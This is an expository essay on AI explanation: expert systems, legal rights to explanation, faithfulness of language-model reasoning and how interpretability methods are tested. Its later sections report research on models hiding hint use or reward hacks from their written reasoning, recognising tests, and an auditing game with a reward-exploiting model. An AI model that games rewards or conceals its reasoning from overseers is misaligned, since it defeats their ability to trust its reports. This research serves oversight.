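Early medical programs could accurately show how they reached their conclusions but often could not justify the reasoning. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, gave advice on bacterial infections using several hundred if–then rules written with the help of experts. When it asked for a fact about the patient, a doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had used. These were faithful causal explanations, because the program displayed the same rules it ran.

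William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that they did not include the reasons behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and can permanently stain the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without storing this reason, so it could not pass the reason on to students. A doctor who knows the reason can also judge when to break the rule, for instance if a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work.

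William Swartout designed XPLAIN, described in a 1983 paper of the same name, to keep the missing grounds. He applied it to a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. XPLAIN started from two bodies of knowledge:

- facts about the field, such as that both digitalis and high blood calcium make dangerous heart rhythms more likely; and
- principles for acting on such facts, such as reducing the dose when something else increases the same danger.

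An automatic programmer combined the two into a working program and recorded each step. If the program requested a patient's calcium level and the doctor asked why, XPLAIN could use the record to explain that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous, so the program would lower the dose if the level was high.

In this program, the fact that justified a step was also the reason the step was there, so one explanation could cover both. The justification was still only as good as the facts people had entered. Training a network leaves no record of what justifies each weight. The optimisation procedure keeps a weight because that weight reduced errors on the training examples, regardless of why those examples are the way they are.

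### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

A trained model can therefore make correct decisions for reasons that would not justify them. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, tested this in areas of law where they knew the right rule. They generated artificial cases from the rule, trained small networks on them, and tested the networks on one condition of the rule at a time.

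Suppose the loan model's rule is right, and a faulty model ignores past defaults and approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor. Their decisions differ only for high earners with a past default and no guarantor. If these make up 1% of applicants, the faulty model is 99% accurate. But if it is tested only on high earners without guarantors, half of whom have a past default, it approves them all and is only 50% accurate.

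The first experiment repeated a 1993 study by Trevor Bench-Capon, which used an invented welfare benefit that pays pensioners' costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant has to meet six conditions, including a minimum age (60 for women, 65 for men) and a limit on distance from the hospital (under 50 miles if the spouse is an in-patient, at least 50 if an out-patient). Each case had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones.

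Ineligible applicants could fail several conditions at once in one kind of training data, while each failed exactly one in the other. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | New cases, often several failures | New cases, exactly one failure | Only age and sex matter | Only distance and patient type matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, often several failures | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
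| 50,000 cases, often several failures | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 cases, exactly one failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, exactly one failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The networks in the first row were 99% accurate, although they had learned almost nothing about two of the six conditions. The ineligible applicants failed about four conditions on average, so a network could ignore those two and still usually give the right answer. Changing which cases the networks trained on helped much more than adding data of the same kind, which helped only a little.

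The second experiment used the Dutch law on when someone must pay for damage they caused. The rule depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. After training on about 35% of them, networks were 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary test data. One condition is that the act must be imputable to the person, meaning roughly that they can be held responsible for it. In 87.5% of test cases where only this condition failed, the networks with three hidden layers still predicted that the person had to pay.

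There were only 16 such cases, but Steging and colleagues averaged the results over 50 rounds of training. The model's overall accuracy would be little comfort to a person who wrongly had to pay because of this error. The tests don't require access to the network's internals, but whoever writes them must already know the right rule, and lenders have no such rule for who will repay.

### What does European law require?

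Lawmakers who give people a right to an explanation have to choose, at least implicitly, which kind. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a refusal much like the one in the loan example. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. According to the Austrian court, this explanation contradicted the decision.

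The Court decided the case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court ruled that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. A company can't avoid the duty by saying its system is too complex. If it claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

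This requires a causal explanation. The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible reason that a lender thinks of afterwards. The Court suggests that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

For the Court, the explanation's purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. It does not have to show that the decision was right. Sovrano and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring more, with causal explanations mostly after a decision and justifications, based on what the rules permit or require, both before and after. Babic and colleagues would give priority to the justification. But the applicant needs the causal explanation first to know what to dispute. For example, someone who learns that a past default led to the refusal can reply that the default was another person's.

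Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right also covers decisions in which a human took part. The GDPR's rule concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

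The first half of this right requires a functional explanation of the role that the AI system as a whole plays in the lender's procedure. A lender might say that the model makes a recommendation and an employee can overrule it. The second half is ambiguous, because the "main elements" of a decision could be its causes or the grounds the lender offers for it. The causal reading seems better, because a lender that gave only good-sounding grounds would defeat the purpose of the right, but the article's wording doesn't settle which reading is correct.

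It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. An amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates, which suggests the right already applies. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no system until they take effect.

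### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader can treat this text as an account of what caused the answer, but only if it is faithful to how the model reached that answer. A reader can also treat the text as an argument that the answer is right. If it is a valid derivation, it supports the answer even if the model reached it some other way.

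In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested faithfulness with hints:

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

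Adding the hint is an intervention on the input, so when it changes the answer, the researchers know one of the answer's causes. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

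They also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six tasks the models mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In some cases they wrote a long argument for the wrong answer instead. Someone who read such an argument as a justification could have found the mistake only if they knew the subject well enough to check it.

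These tests used hints that a model can follow without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it is harder for a model to hide what it is doing when a task is too hard to do without written steps, because the text then has to contain much of the computation.

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which its penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its account, so anyone who read only that account would have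 overestimated how much its behaviour had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

### Answers that can be checked

When anyone can verify the justification for an answer, it matters much less whether the model's description of its reasoning is accurate. The clearest case is a machine-checked proof. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Readers don't have to trust the author, but they do have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

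On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

The proof establishes the theorem but does not show how the agents found it. Live Science reported a dispute over that question in September 2026. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. Rechecking the proof would not help settle the dispute, because the proof would be equally valid under either account. Evidence about what led the agents to the proof would have to come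 from elsewhere, such as records of their work and of the model's training data.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to prove each answer correct by replying to questions from a verifier, a fixed program that accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier must be sound, which means that it has only a small probability of accepting a wrong answer, whatever the input and the model's replies. This guarantee holds even if the model is faulty or dishonest. Training increases the share of inputs for which the model answers correctly and the verifier accepts.

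Their experiments used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 36 and 84 it is 12. To prove this, the model supplies two further numbers, −2 and 1, and the verifier checks that

- 12 divides both 36 and 84, and
- (−2 × 36) + (1 × 84) = 12.

Any number that divides both 36 and 84 must also divide the left side of the equation, so it must divide 12 and cannot be larger than 12. The model could not prove the wrong answer 6, because any sum of multiples of 36 and 84 is a multiple of 12, and so no pair of integers would satisfy the equation with 6 on the right side.

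The researchers tried two ways of training a small transformer to do this. In the first, it imitated records of successful exchanges with the verifier. In the second, it generated its own exchanges and learned from the ones the verifier accepted. Imitation alone produced a model that answered about 99% of questions correctly but could prove only about 60% of its answers. Adding the second method raised the share it could prove to about 78%. Imitating records that also included the intermediate steps of the calculation raised that share to about 96%.

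The gap between 99% and 60% shows that a network can often find the right answer without being able to prove it correct. Even a successful proof doesn't show how the network computed the answer, because the verifier never examines the weights.

A proof-based explanation needs a precise definition of a correct answer and an efficient way to check a proof of it. A prediction that an applicant will not repay a loan has neither. It would be easier to have a model prove that a refusal follows from the lender's published rules, and the applicant could then check the proof without seeing the model. Whether those rules are good would still depend on evidence about who repays and on whether it is fair to judge people that way.

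## How can a good explanation be told from a bad one?

Researchers have to choose a test for whether an explanation of a model is good, and their choice affects which explanations pass. No program can check this the way a small program can check that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 36 and 84.

### Testing with experts, with volunteers and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation.

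In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. For example, loan officers might review a model's refusals with and without explanations while researchers count the mistakes the officers catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but they directly measure whether an explanation helps experts do the task. An unfaithful explanation can still score well, because officers who receive explanations may catch more mistakes just by spending longer on each file.

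Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that people without special training can do. Participants may

- choose the better of two explanations,
- predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or
- work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation).

Participants who read the lender's false letter, which blames the refusal on a low income, might well prefer it to the true explanation. In a counterfactual simulation, they would probably answer that the applicant needs to earn more, and running the model would show that they were wrong. But simulation tests only whether an explanation predicts what a model does. An explanation of the second loan model in terms of *u* would give participants a perfect score, even though that model has no such unit.

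Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list, instead of testing explanations on people. This takes little effort, but a short rule can still be inaccurate. "Approve everyone" is about as short as a rule can be, and it is wrong for three of the eight possible applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such measures mainly for kinds of model that people have already shown they can understand. To learn which formal measures predict success, they also suggest recording how well each method works on each real task, though every entry would need its own experiment.

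### What would show that an explanation is wrong?

The right test also depends on what the explanation claims.

| Kind of explanation | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The model refused this applicant because of the past default. | The model still refuses after someone clears the default and leaves everything else unchanged. |
| Functional: the mapping computed | The model approves people who have a guarantor or who combine a high income with a clean record. | The model decides a new application differently. |
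| Functional: the role of a part | The unit *u* helps the model approve high earners with clean records. | *u* switches on for someone with a default, or switching it off never changes a decision. |
| Justificatory: proof of behaviour | The model refuses everyone with a default and no guarantor. | The model approves one such applicant. |
| Justificatory: justification of the decision | Loans to such people lose money. | Accurate records show that these loans make money. |

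Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. If the records show that these loans make money, the lender has lost its justification, but the default still caused the refusal.

Some disappointing results, such as a bound of zero on a model's accuracy, don't refute anything. An explanation that looks absurd may also be correct. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, point out that the fault may lie in the explanation method or in the model itself, and that we can't tell which by looking at the explanation. The image model that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, for example, had an explanation that looked absurd but was true.

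### Do explanations help people?

Barez and colleagues measure the usefulness of an explanation as

share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it.

Suppose all eight combinations of features are equally common. Someone who knows only that the loan model approves most applications can guess "approve" every time and be right in 5/8 of cases. The rule "approve anyone with a guarantor" raises this to 7/8, a gain of 2/8. The full rule is always right, a gain of 3/8. By this measure, the short rule provides two-thirds of the possible benefit, although it wrongly predicts refusal for high earners with clean records and no guarantor.

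In some of the best-known experiments with people, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see its workings, but kept its predictions the same. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

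These results weaken the case for using simple, transparent models so that people can supervise them. Participants could simulate the models but still failed at one of the tasks that simulation was supposed to help with. They weren't professional valuers, though, so experts might do better.

Some researchers object to judging explanations by user studies because, according to Nauta and colleagues, they think such studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect over ones that reflect the network more accurately, and because other researchers can rarely replicate the results. The first objection is a good reason to test faithfulness separately, but user studies are still needed, since a faithful explanation may be useless to the person who receives it.

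### Explanations that hardly depend on the model

One way to test faithfulness is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image model. They ran two tests:

- **Random weights.** They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after.
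- **Random labels.** They trained a network of the same design on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not change when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that draws outlines without using a trained model.

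A method that marked every "yes" on a loan application would fail in the same way. It would mark the refused applicant's high income and past default regardless of the model's weights.

The test can be too strict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, because its maps highlighted the object the model had learned to use. In a picture of a single object, maps for very different models may look alike because there is little else to highlight.

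The test can also be too lenient. A method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would pass, since new weights would produce new patterns.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the right ones.

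In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word fed to a trained model with a random code, using a new code every time the word occurred. The scores then fell to about chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure.

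The descriptions of the random models may well have been true. A random network still treats the same word similarly each time, so one of its features might respond only to "loan". A high score is therefore not evidence that the feature came from training.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how many words each feature responds to, which they measured as entropy. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but not in those of the random models. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those for a random network. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps scored 100% on untrained networks, which is another reason to do so.

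Newer methods need similar checks. Activation verbalisers are language models trained to describe what another model's activations contain. Barez and colleagues report that many of them may reconstruct the other model's input text and infer an explanation from that. A verbaliser that did this could give a sensible account of the text without revealing anything about the other model's computation.

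### Problems with a known answer

Researchers can also test methods on problems where they know what a good method should find. Mueller and colleagues released a benchmark for this, MIB, in 2025. One half tests how well methods find the parts of a language model that matter for a task, and the other tests how well they find where a model represents a particular variable. In the second half, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it learns from examples of the target variable, while sparse autoencoders do not.

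Another benchmark, AxBench, tests how well methods can steer a language model towards a given concept. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that prompting and finetuning often work better than methods based on a model's internals. This is evidence about which method to use for steering, but it doesn't show that the explanations behind the internals-based methods are false, because a feature may be described correctly and still be a poor means of controlling the model.

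In an auditing game, some researchers plant a secret in a model and others try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed would get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, including exploiting their known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

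The game is a demanding test because a team with a plausible but wrong answer loses. But the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show how much studying the model's internals helped. An objective that arises by accident may also be harder to find than a planted one.

### How often do researchers test their explanations?

In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024.

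| What the paper contains | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new explanation method | 77% |
| A claim to have tested faithfulness | 56% |
| A new measure of explanation quality | 17% |
| A formal definition of what the explanation should achieve | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

The smaller figures are rough, because the researchers agreed with 22 of the 25 language-model answers they checked by hand. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten, those errors alone could account for most of an 11% share. The gap between 77% and 11% is too large for such errors to explain. The 56% figure counts claims, and the survey did not assess the quality of the tests behind them.

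An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues covered 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. About a third offered only examples that looked convincing, and about a fifth included a user study. The two reviews chose their papers differently, so user studies may not have become rarer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had picked a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. Fifteen checked their explanations against expert knowledge, which tests plausibility better than faithfulness. Only four ran user studies, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

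Fifteen of the 34 survey respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said explanations had helped them at least moderately. Both could be true, since an explanation can suggest a bug that the developer then confirms by other means. But people who find explanations helpful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and someone who can't check an explanation may not notice when it has misled them.

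Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put definitions and tests ahead of new explanation methods. One objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that people who built deep networks could see the networks' predictions improving, but work on explanation methods has no comparable sign of progress.

### Proposed standards

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their standards from the philosophy of science. They list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy and simplicity are familiar examples. A less familiar one is co-explanation, which measures how far an explanation connects separate observations:

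co-explanation = log [ P(all observations) / product of P(each observation) ],

where each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose an explanation implies that two applicants will get the same decision but leaves open which one. Each then has a 1/2 chance of refusal. Multiplying these gives 1/4, but the explanation puts the chance that the model refuses both at 1/2. The ratio is 2, so the explanation earns 1 bit for connecting the two cases.

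A good explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. Suppose the lender says it refused an applicant because of low income, learns that the income was high, and changes the explanation to "the income was too low for an applicant of this type", which could fit any refusal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these virtues to criticise research on circuits, which mostly studies one circuit at a time and seldom finds general principles. They also suggest that cataloguing every feature of a model may be like naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved. Their list is less helpful for choosing between two explanations with different virtues. Accuracy and simplicity often conflict, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure simplicity.

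Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They argue that current claims often fall short because intervening on a feature affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as intervening on a different feature.

They imagine a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor", and a neuron that causes the masculine word. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell whether the neuron detects doctors or men. Only if it detects doctors would the model be guessing gender from a person's job. Sentences about male nurses and female doctors would show which it detects, so an explanation has to hold for inputs unlike those that suggested it. Lee and colleagues mention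 a real case in which a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Orgad and colleagues propose actionability as a standard. Research is actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose beyond interpretability itself. They judge actionability by how precisely the research describes the action and how good the evidence is that the action works. A circuit study with no recommendations scores low on both, though they still value such work as a starting point for others.

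Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects how the model really behaves. Whether it is depends on the application, because a false theory can also lead to success. A doctor who refused to bleed patients because he believed it angered the gods would have saved lives. Orgad and colleagues partly guard against this by asking for comparisons with simpler methods and for effects that leave the model's other abilities intact.

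The most detailed proposal comes from Barez and colleagues, who evaluate explanations of a model's internals on five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** do the importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene?
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour does the explanation account for?
- **Stability:** does the result survive a new random seed, different settings or a paraphrased prompt?
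- **Causal validity:** are the identified parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- **Human interpretability:** can people use the explanation to predict the model or fix it?

They want researchers to report all five measures, including unfavourable results, and to compare the chosen parts with random sets of the same size. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of resources, that people could define the measures differently and that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary.

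A low specificity score doesn't always mean that an explanation is bad. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of other behaviours. Suppose the lender's model also offers a lower interest rate whenever *u* is on. Switching *u* off changes the approval decision for one of the eight applications and the rate for two. The intervention's specificity for approvals is therefore 1/(1 + 2), or one third, even though the description of *u* is still correct.

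None of the five dimensions measures whether the model's output was right. A complete and stable explanation of a discriminatory loan model could get the top score on all five, and a refused applicant would still have good reason to complain.

### Measurable tasks or full understanding?

Researchers also disagree about how much of a model an explanation needs to cover. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a practical goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and measures progress on a proxy task, a related problem that researchers can study in today's models.

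The best argument for this change is the team's own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. Reconstruction improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the autoencoders became useful. The team learned more once it tried them on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on their features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this turned out to be mostly false. Nanda adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting new hypotheses, but that simpler methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

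The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only one pair of prompts, and they understood little else about what was happening inside the model.

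Leo Gao defends the older aim in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025). He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once, and testing behaviour to printing a few values at a time and guessing. His more important argument is that future models will probably differ a great deal from current ones, and a developer who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. The two loan models, for example, agreed on every application until the lender began to enter fractions.

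Gao also argues that the ambitious approach has measures of progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that can be devised, so researchers start with weaker tests and make them harder as methods improve. The indirect-object circuit of 2022 needed 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did so in models they trained from scratch to have few connections, and Gao only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

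A commenter on Gao's post replies that complete understanding is unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in mind. Fully answering even one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* likewise doubts that anyone could explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. These objections apply to understanding everything at once, but understanding modestly more could still make researchers' predictions about new models more reliable.

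DeepMind's approach has given developers more that they can use now, but the Sonnet example also relies on an explanation. The 8% figure is informative only if subtracting the difference made the model stop recognising tests without disturbing it in some other way. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also warns that researchers can optimise for a proxy task and miss the real problem. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss any model that deceives people without writing this down.

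A proxy task is a good test of an explanation only if someone with a false explanation would probably fail it. Researchers can successfully steer a model with hardly any explanation of how it works, so steering is a weak test. The auditing game is much stronger, because the teams had to identify the model's objective. Google DeepMind also counts that game as a proxy task, and regards it as a direct test of whether researchers understand what is happening inside a model.
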